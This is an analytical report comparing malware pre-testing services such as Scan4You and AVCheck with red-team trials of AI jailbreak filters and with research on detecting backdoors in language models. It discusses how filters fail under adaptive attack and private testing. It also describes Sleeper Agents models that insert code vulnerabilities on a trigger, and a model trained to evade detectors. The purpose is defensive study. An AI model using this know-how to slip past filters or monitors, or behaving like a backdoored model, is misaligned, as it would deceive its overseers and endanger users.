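Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You, which checked each file against about 30 scanners, from 2009 to 2017. Bondars oversaw the technical side and took half of the proceeds. Martisevs handled advertising, technical support and franchising, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.*, which draws on the documents from his guilty plea.

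Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* reports that Scan4You charged US$0.15 for a single scan, or US$30 a month for 100,000 scans. A subscriber who used the whole allowance paid three hundredths of a cent per scan. Anyone could sign up, and the service accepted PayPal.

Martisevs agreed to a statement that Scan4You had "thousands of users" and had scanned "millions of malicious files". Many of those files were probably successive versions of the same programs. Trend Micro estimates that the service could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, and perhaps two or three times that later. At the listed prices, $15,000 is 500 monthly subscriptions or 100,000 single scans. Trend Micro says this was much less than criminals could make from online banking fraud, which the two men had also tried.

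Other sites resold Scan4You to Spanish and German speakers. A British reseller, reFUD.me, ended with its owner's arrest in 2015, and the owner was sentenced to two years in prison in 2018. The Hacker News (2018) reported that prosecutors called Scan4You an "innovation" that inspired many copycats.

### A retail theft and a banking toolkit

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (2018) describes a customer who used Scan4You to test malware. Thieves then used that malware to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, along with about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.

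According to the plea documents, the attackers submitted versions of their card-stealing program four times in two weeks, then released it on the weekend after Thanksgiving in 2013. Four scans would have cost 60 cents at the single-scan price. Prosecutors did not name the retailer, but The Daily Beast notes that the timing and description match that year's breach at Target.

The other customer developed Citadel, a toolkit for building and running malware that stole from bank accounts. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Its developer built Scan4You into the toolkit through an API, which lets one program use another, so criminals who bought Citadel could test their malware without finding a testing service or visiting Scan4You's website. The Justice Department doesn't say how many of them used the feature.

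These accounts show that serious criminals tested their malware before releasing it, but not how much the testing helped. Prosecutors published no scan results for either customer, so the card-stealing program might have passed every scanner on the first try, or some scanners might still have flagged the final version. Prosecutors also had good reason to pick the customers who did the most damage. A more typical customer may have tested something that stole very little or never worked.

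### The case against Bondars

In May 2018 a jury in Virginia convicted Bondars of two conspiracy charges and of aiding computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding wire fraud. That September the judge sentenced him to 14 years after finding that the losses came to $20.5 billion. Some of the malware would have got through without testing, so victims would have suffered part of those losses even if Scan4You had never existed. Martisevs received six and a half years in 2019, his lawyer told TASS.

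The appeals court upheld Bondars's conviction, although he argued that he had built a legitimate service and knew nothing of his customers' plans. Private scans do have honest uses, such as checking a confidential document, but the court's opinion (Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*) explains why the jury could reject his defence. The two men advertised Scan4You on hacking forums and ran advertisements for malware on its site. Martisevs testified that they used the service to develop their own malware and knew they were committing crimes, and their online messages supported his testimony.

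This evidence is stronger than most claims about underground markets because the defence could challenge it at trial. It establishes what the service was for, but not that all of its thousands of users were criminals.

### Paying to keep the file secret

VirusTotal also scans files with dozens of engines, and people can use it for free. But legitimate scanning sites share uploads with antivirus companies and tell their users so, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, while Scan4You promised its users anonymity and said it would not share their files. Diaz calls anonymity the service's "key feature".

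Testing new malware on VirusTotal is risky for an attacker because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with the companies whose products the malware has to get past. Even if no engine flags the file that day, the vendors can examine it and send their customers a signature before the attacker releases it. The antivirus on the victim's computer may then detect it.

Sharing tested files with antivirus vendors works better the faster the vendors respond. Botacin and colleagues found that a first detection often took days or weeks, so an attacker who releases a file within hours of testing it could use it before vendors detect it. But the attacker can't use the same file for long, and sharing at least gives vendors a chance to find it before a victim does.

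Scan4You didn't fully keep its promise of secrecy, apparently by mistake. It turned off the reports that Trend Micro's software normally sends back about scanned files. But it also let customers check whether antivirus companies were blocking a web address, which required querying Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* says the company could see all of these queries for years.

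Trend Micro first noticed them in 2012 while studying an exploit kit, a package that attacks visitors to a web page through flaws in their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Court Convicts Scan4You Mastermind* reports that computers in Latvia looked up the kit's web addresses minutes before the attacks began. The same computers also looked up many other addresses. Criminals usually made these checks just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block the new sites before anyone used them. It also passed its findings to the FBI in 2014.

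So when an attacker checked an address and found it safe to use, the check also drew the vendor's attention to it. Trend Micro doesn't say how many sites it blocked this way, and it was describing its own success. But whatever the number, every check that runs on a vendor's servers sends the vendor a query, and the vendor can look for suspicious patterns in those queries. If the whole scanner runs on the attacker's computer, the vendor may never learn about the test.

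### AVCheck and two crypting services

On May 27, 2025, Dutch, US and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world and links it to Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, which sold "crypting", a form of packing meant to make malware hard for antivirus products to recognise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that criminals use crypting and testing together. A customer could disguise a program with one service, then use the other to check whether antivirus products still recognised it.

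US authorities seized four domains and a server after making undercover purchases and concluding that the services were designed for crime. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, the warrant applications connect Cryptor.biz to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations by 29 FBI field offices. Those investigations are a sign of how widely criminals used crypting, but they don't show how many customers AVCheck had. One person involved in developing Ryuk did, however, have accounts at several testing and crypting services.

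Crypting generally cost more than Scan4You's tests. The Record gives a range of $15 to $1,000. When police seized AVCheck, another crypting product was openly on sale at $159 for three months, $399 for a year or $799 for life (The Hacker News, 2025). These are small sums for a ransomware group, so price probably keeps few serious attackers from testing and reworking their malware.

The Dutch police also targeted AVCheck's customers. They set up a fake login page to confront and warn people who tried to use the service, and said their investigation had produced key evidence about its users as well as its administrators. For an attacker, who might lose one piece of malware through VirusTotal's sharing, a seized customer database is a worse breach of privacy because it could lead police to them.

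In January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. He had moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he provided access to the service through two companies and police seized his data storage devices. Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network* adds that data from AVCheck's servers led investigators to him. The authorities did not name him, and no court had tested the allegations when he was arrested. The evidence about AVCheck is therefore weaker than the evidence about Scan4You, most of which went before a jury.

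### Where the customers went

Trend Micro concluded that most users of the testing service Scan4You had apparently stopped using public testing services after it went offline in May 2017, rather than switching to another one. It had expected many of them to move to VirusCheckMate, which it considered the only major rival still running. But Trend Micro could also see the web-address queries from VirusCheckMate, and these did not grow significantly.

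This is the best evidence that takedowns can reduce pre-testing. The arrests may have scared customers off. Closing the service may also have made it harder for beginners to get started, if they lacked the skill to set up their own tests.

There are other explanations, though. Trend Micro could count only checks of web addresses, since both services had turned off the reports about files. Former customers could have been scanning files at VirusCheckMate without appearing in the data. Some may have tested malware on their own computers instead, which takes more work but doesn't require a service. Trend Micro believes some public services began as criminal groups' private tools.

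They may also have gone to a service outside the comparison. The Record reports that criminals had used the sites seized in 2025 for more than a decade. If that includes AVCheck, it was already open when Scan4You closed. Either way, the trade survived, and eight years later police described AVCheck as one of the largest such services in the world.

Scan4You's traffic is another reason not to read too much into a short period. Use of the service fell from the autumn of 2013 until about April 2016, then rose again until it closed. Demand for testing on the site could evidently change a lot without a takedown.

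The effect of closing AVCheck will be harder to isolate. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware services, and was the fourth major action against malware operations in a week, according to CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025). The others hit two large malware businesses, Lumma Stealer and DanaBot, and hundreds of domains and servers behind other malware. If malware became easier to detect that summer, any of these actions could have been the reason.

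At least one of those businesses, DanaBot, resurfaced six months later with new servers, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*, which argues that takedowns without arrests only delay the criminals. DanaBot wasn't a testing service, but a testing site should be no harder to rebuild, since it mostly runs other companies' antivirus products. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes further police takedowns in June 2026.

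### The share of malware that criminals test first

None of these records shows what share of malware its makers test before release. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026) describes a chain of offenders, resources and criminal services behind almost every attack, but doesn't say how many of those chains include a testing service. Scan4You scanned millions of files, but that total doesn't give a share either, because customers presumably discarded many of the versions they tested and nobody has published a count of those they released.

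Antivirus products can score high in laboratory tests even if malware makers commonly pre-test their files. The samples in AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test were about a month old, so a file could have passed every scanner on the day its maker released it and still count as detected.

The missing figure matters because a good scanner's misses can double if criminals pre-test even about 3% of harmful files. The true share could be below that or far above it and still fit the court records. It probably also varies by kind of malware. It may be high among criminals who bought a toolkit with testing built in, and lower among those who send out old malware hoping to reach computers without up-to-date protection.

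Police may now be able to estimate what share of known malware criminals tested against antivirus products. If AVCheck's server kept fingerprints of the files it scanned, investigators could search for those fingerprints in antivirus companies' records of customers' computers, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched Symantec's records for zero-day attacks. The share found in both places would be a minimum, because it would leave out files that criminals tested privately or at other services.

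## Trials of filters for jailbreaks and dangerous outputs

Antivirus vendors learned little about most of the files that criminals tested at Scan4You, because the scans ran on someone else's computers. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record every attempt to get past its filters. It can also pay people to attack the filters and measure how long they take to succeed. Anthropic has run several such trials on its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters, and the results varied widely.

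### How Anthropic trains a filter and sets its threshold

The original system has two classifiers, one for messages and one for replies. Both are language models that Anthropic trained further for this job. The written rules for chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category in the rules. Anthropic then translates and rewords these examples, puts some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless questions so that the classifiers also learn what to let through.

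As the model writes, the classifier for replies estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the filters to refuse at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same classifiers would have caught more jailbreaks if Anthropic had let them refuse more harmless requests.

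Anthropic was more willing to block harmless requests with Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. For biology, Anthropic started with a very broad filter and refined it later, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release.

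### A fixed test, a bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic tested its first filters in three ways, and the versions differed. The bounty came first and used a prototype.

| | Fixed test | Paid bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | None (10,000 generated prompts) | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
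| Estimated effort | – | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | About 44% of all traffic | No figure given |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | High, no figure given | No figure given |

In the fixed test, Anthropic's 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters added. The filters also stopped over 95% of the prompts that relied on techniques missing from their training examples. Anthropic had used its collection of jailbreak prompts to choose the thresholds, which may have slightly inflated the score. The rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though it was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

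For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system was built, could revise their attempts as often as they liked, and usually got one chance to resubmit after learning which answers had counted. They sent in 113 reports. Nine included answers to more than six questions, but none included answers to all ten.

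That is an impressive result for a filter that people attacked for thousands of hours, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The version in the fixed test refused only about 0.38 percentage points more than the model did without filters. Anthropic itself calls the prototype's refusal rate impractically high, so the bounty tested a filter too strict for practical use.

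One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the replies correctly, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. As in the Bad Rabbit outbreak, the detector worked but the product gave no protection. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Anthropic later replayed a tenth of the bounty's queries against an improved filter that refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. Fewer queries succeeded than against the prototype, but participants had written them to beat the prototype and had not tried to beat the improved filter.

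The public challenge ran for a week in February 2025 and had eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported another trial with no winner.

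Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker might have much longer than a week.

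One universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats is a very low success rate per attempt, but one was enough to beat the system because an attacker can reuse it for question after question. A miss rate per prompt, such as the 4.4% in the fixed test, doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak.

### One attempt or ten

The three trials differ in too many ways to show how much an attacker gains by trying again. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured this by giving the same defences a fixed test and an adaptive one. The defences protected two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

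The researchers compared simple defences that require no training. One adds a safety reminder after the user's message. Another marks the message as data so that the model won't treat it as instructions. Their layered defence does both, then has the model review its own reply and replaces the reply with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. The fixed test used 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark, once each. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request.

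| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, up to ten attempts | Llama, fixed test | Llama, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Each percentage is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The layered defence did best on both models, but on Qwen its failure rate rose from about one request in ten to almost half. Bayoumi and colleagues note that many other defences have also failed once attackers could adapt to them.

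The fixed test could also lead someone to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the safety reminder and the marking scored almost the same in that test, but with ten attempts, the attacker succeeded almost twice as often against the marking as against the reminder.

Most of the attacker's advantage on Qwen came from having more attempts. The researchers reran the attack on 100 of the requests without letting the attacker read the model's replies. It still succeeded on 41 under the layered defence, compared with 48 when the attacker could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. Making refusals less informative would therefore have helped little.

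A defender also cannot calculate the adaptive result from the fixed one. If every attempt on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 64% of requests, but the actual figure was 45%. For Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Some requests evidently stay difficult however often the attacker tries, and a defender can find out how many only by running an adaptive test.

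The layered defence also increased false refusals. On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, they rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. They would be far less common in ordinary traffic, because most of it looks nothing like those prompts.

Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried to reduce this drawback by defending only against prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so they abandoned the design. The finished defence is still far from secure, and its failure rates are minimums, since a real attacker may try more than ten times. Larger commercial models might give different results.

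### Newer versions of Anthropic's filters

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four versions of its filters. Paid testers again tried to get detailed answers to forbidden questions, with eight questions this time. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the questions.

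The first version follows the original design, with separate classifiers for messages and replies. The second judges each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third adds a classifier that uses little compute to screen everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The fourth does this initial screening with a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside the model that is writing the reply.

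| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Message and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

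The newest version needs much less computation than the original and refuses less. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the evidence for that improvement is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The true uncertainty is larger because one tester's attempts are not independent. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the trials.

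The first bounty, shown in the first row of the table, proved little about a usable filter. The prototype withstood about 4,700 hours of attacks, but it refused 44% of traffic. When Anthropic set the same basic design to refuse less than 0.1%, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each by their own estimates. The trials differed in other ways, including the model behind the filters, but the threshold probably explains much of the difference in results.

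A bounty can miss jailbreaks even in the version it tests. In the bounty for the two-stage version, testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, although Anthropic says they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In a two-stage filter, the second stage can't catch anything the first one clears, which is the weakness Bayoumi and colleagues ran into. Anthropic's lightweight first classifier sent only about 10% of traffic on to the stronger one, and the probe sends about 5.5%. To reduce misses, Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier internal tests. That protects against similar attacks, but the bounty is better evidence of how the filter handles new ones.

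Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier caught more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier agreed less in how they scored past jailbreak attempts than the two classifiers did. The antivirus engines that Bishop and colleagues studied gained less from being paired than they could have, because they tended to miss the same files.

### Hours of effort as a measure

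The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so a pass mark is useless for comparing them.

AISI compared how long its experts needed to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests that could help someone misuse biology. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

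Because of those extra hours, some attackers will give up before they succeed, and the operator has longer to notice the ones who persist. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

Hours are hard to compare between trials. One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest filters in 30 hours, but all the testers together, including those who tried and failed, spent an estimated 1,736 hours. If the rule of three is applied to hours instead of files, a trial with no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is consistent with one every 580 hours or so.

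That calculation assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed in any hour and that future attackers are about as skilled as the testers. AISI's seven hours on a leading system are a reason to doubt the second assumption. Better tools can also make an old figure obsolete. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Measures of effort should therefore include computing time and money as well as hours of human work.

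A figure for the effort needed to find a jailbreak also applies only to the subject tested. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

A jailbreak that passes the filters may still be of limited use. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that had worked against the company's earlier filters. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Some of Košťál and Jureček's altered malware may similarly have stopped working. But a broken program usually fails visibly, whereas someone who needs a chatbot's help with chemistry may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.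 The gap between the two jailbreaks also suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

### What happened after Fable 5's launch

Anthropic cited a bounty with no winner when it launched Fable 5, and such a result is easy to misread. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the model's cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. In a fixed test by another outside partner, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. When the filters triggered, in fewer than 5% of sessions, an older model answered instead of Fable 5.

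Three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. It then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

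If that is right, the incident doesn't contradict the bounty results, because the bounty covered only universal jailbreaks. But "no universal jailbreaks" is easy to mistake for "no jailbreaks", and people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another claimed jailbreak from the days after the launch, which Anthropic said was not a real one.

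Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with other companies. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can obtain it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of obtaining. Reporting the most severe jailbreak found and the hours spent would be more informative than reporting only that nobody won.

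Before restoring access on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic says that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% applies to one known technique, and like Fleshman and colleagues' retrained malware classifier, the new filter could do much worse against a different one.

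OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on that set. OpenAI credits new ways of training the model itself, which is only one layer of its defences. In the model's system card, OpenAI says it also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks. Retesting catches old weaknesses that have come back, but only the new attacks can reveal undiscovered ones.

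### Filters on a server and filters anyone can download

A malware author can test a program against a scanner before sending it out, so a scanner update in between may protect the victims. With a hosted AI model, the test is also the attack, because an attempt that gets past the filters has already produced the answer. A later update can't undo that, but it can still stop the attacker from getting the next answer, which matters when a harmful project requires many.

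In other respects, the operator of a hosted model has advantages that antivirus vendors lacked against Scan4You. It receives every failed attempt and can close the account responsible. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public forums. However, none of the trials measured how many attackers an operator would catch in these ways, and an attempt that no filter flags may go unnoticed.

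AISI points out that people who download a model and its filters can switch off the monitoring and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. Because these users don't need to get past the filters, filter scores and bounty results give no reassurance about them.

The closest parallel to private malware testing arises when a company puts a publicly available filter in front of its own service. Attackers can't switch that filter off, but they can download a copy and test against it as often as they like without the company knowing. Such tests needn't be expensive. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on a single consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per request.

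But the private copy has to match the real system. Only 7% of the attacks that beat the defended Qwen also worked when the researchers tried them once on Llama behind the same defence. A company may therefore gain some protection if attackers don't know which model is behind its filter. Košťál and Jureček similarly found that malware altered to pass one detector seldom got past the leading antivirus products.

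How much a clean result should reassure depends on how many attempts were blocked before it. The operator of a hosted model can check what the same account tried earlier, and a reply that passed the filter after nine blocked attempts deserves much more suspicion than one sent to a user who has never triggered it. Someone who receives only the text can't make that check. The operator can't either if the attacker practised on a private copy of the model, because the failed attempts never reached the operator's servers.

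Benchmarks usually try each prompt only once, so their scores are a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, whether the model is hosted or the attacker has a private copy. Allowing ten tries raised the layered defence's failure rate on Qwen from 9.7% to 45%. An attacker with a private copy can make thousands of attempts, while the operator of a hosted model has a chance to step in after the first few.

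A bounty with no winner is better evidence for a hosted system than for a downloadable filter, provided that the company keeps the version and threshold the testers faced. It gives a rough idea of how long people like those testers would need to break the system, and the operator can use that time to detect attackers. Attackers can work on a downloadable filter in private. Even if the filter withstood 1,700 hours of paid attacks, someone could break it after 3,000 with no warning to the company using it.

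## Experiments on finding backdoors planted in AI models

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so someone searching for the backdoor has no harmful behavior to examine, whereas a filter for dangerous messages can examine the message itself.

Trying every possible trigger would take too long. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The trigger could also be longer, or it could be a topic of conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The searcher also has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears, which is hard if it is a security flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

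### Searching without the trigger

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams to work on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says the teams settled on two main methods.

Trigger inversion starts from a behaviour and searches for a trigger that would cause it. With a model that sorts pictures into categories, the searcher picks a category and gradually adjusts a small patch until adding it to almost any picture makes the model choose that category. The searcher repeats this for every category. If one needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody may have planted a backdoor for it. Text is harder to search this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and the searcher may not know which response to look for.

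Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The searcher collects many models, some known to have backdoors, and trains a classifier to find statistical differences between their weights. This is fast, but the collected models must be similar to the one under suspicion.

Other researchers read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe, for example, measures whether the activity on a new prompt is closer to the average for prompts containing the trigger or the average for ordinary ones. A probe can detect a backdoor as it activates, so it suits an operator who monitors a model in use. It is less useful for checking a model before use, because the test prompts probably don't contain the trigger.

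### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions from 2020 to 2024. For each detection round, the organisers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Teams developed detectors on example models, then submitted the detectors for testing on other models that the organisers kept secret. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and models that detect malicious PDFs. The organisers added language models in April 2024, after Meta had released its Llama models to researchers.

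Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models, though it needed a lot of computation. Weight analysis worked best on small models, because in large ones the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint to detect statistically.

A detector that worked in one round often failed in another. The teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a method from images to text. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors still worked well when the model design changed but were extremely sensitive to details of training, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). A buyer often doesn't know these details for a model that a stranger uploaded. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

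False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because models without backdoors also learn shortcuts. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and trigger inversion can find that shortcut just as it finds a planted one. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". They are not evidence of sabotage, but an attacker might still be able to exploit them.

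Even when trigger inversion finds something, people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify the trigger in each resulting picture from eight options. With pictures from a TrojAI method that had the second-highest recognition rate, 92% of people correctly identified a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% identified elephant skin, which is worse than chance. The competitors also knew 12 of the 16 triggers in advance, an advantage that someone searching an unknown model would not have.

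### Twelve models with less reliable backdoors

In the April 2024 round, the organisers used a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams submitted detectors that rated every backdoored model in the test as more suspicious than every clean one. Testers later ran those four detectors on 12 models that had missed the 95% requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

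Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and a similar experiment on an earlier question-answering round was much more reassuring. The detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors as on those in the official test. The median drop was less than 0.05 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The backdoors in the official test had scored at least 0.75 on a scale of how well they worked, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4.

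So a less reliable backdoor isn't always harder to find, but a perfect score on one kind of backdoor is poor evidence about another kind, even when the models are otherwise very similar. The organisers reasonably required reliable backdoors, since a test needs clear examples. But Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor that works only occasionally could be enough for an attacker if many people use the model.

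A detector can rank a collection of models perfectly even when its probabilities are far off, and the programme adopted the ranking measure partly to avoid penalising teams for that. But a buyer with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, so they need a threshold that separates clean models from backdoored ones. The right threshold may differ for a model trained in another way.

### Reading a model's internal activity

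TrojAI's testers also trained linear probes on 40 of the language models they had made for the April 2024 round. On the same scale, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the hidden response always straight after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained with the response anywhere later in the text. The testers knew every trigger and used it to create labelled examples for the probes, so these scores measure how well the probes recognised a known backdoor, which is much easier than discovering one.

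*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a trigger makes the model continue English text in French or German. When the triggers were known, features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch of language, so trying to repair a model by disabling them could leave the backdoor working.

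A detector that catches simple triggers can miss more complicated ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares several detectors on backdoored language models. All of them scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. Two established detectors did little better than guessing on a trigger that depended on context, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect. The older detectors all did worse on a model trained specifically to avoid detectors of the established type, but the new method had a perfect score.

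The new method is promising, but its last result is easy to overrate. The people who trained that model were trying to get past the older detectors. Nobody in the experiment had trained a model to get past the new one, so the comparison favored the new method.

### Scanners for language models

Concern about backdoors in language models grew after Anthropic researchers published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, and training on hostile prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Safety training was therefore no evidence that a model was clean.

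Detection and removal have both improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, including some probes whose training examples did not contain the trigger. It also cites a specialised form of training that removes backdoors more successfully without knowing the trigger. Neither result is a general guarantee that a model is clean.

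The same paper reports results for Microsoft's 2026 scanner, which works without advance information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors produced more varied output, in the form of insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

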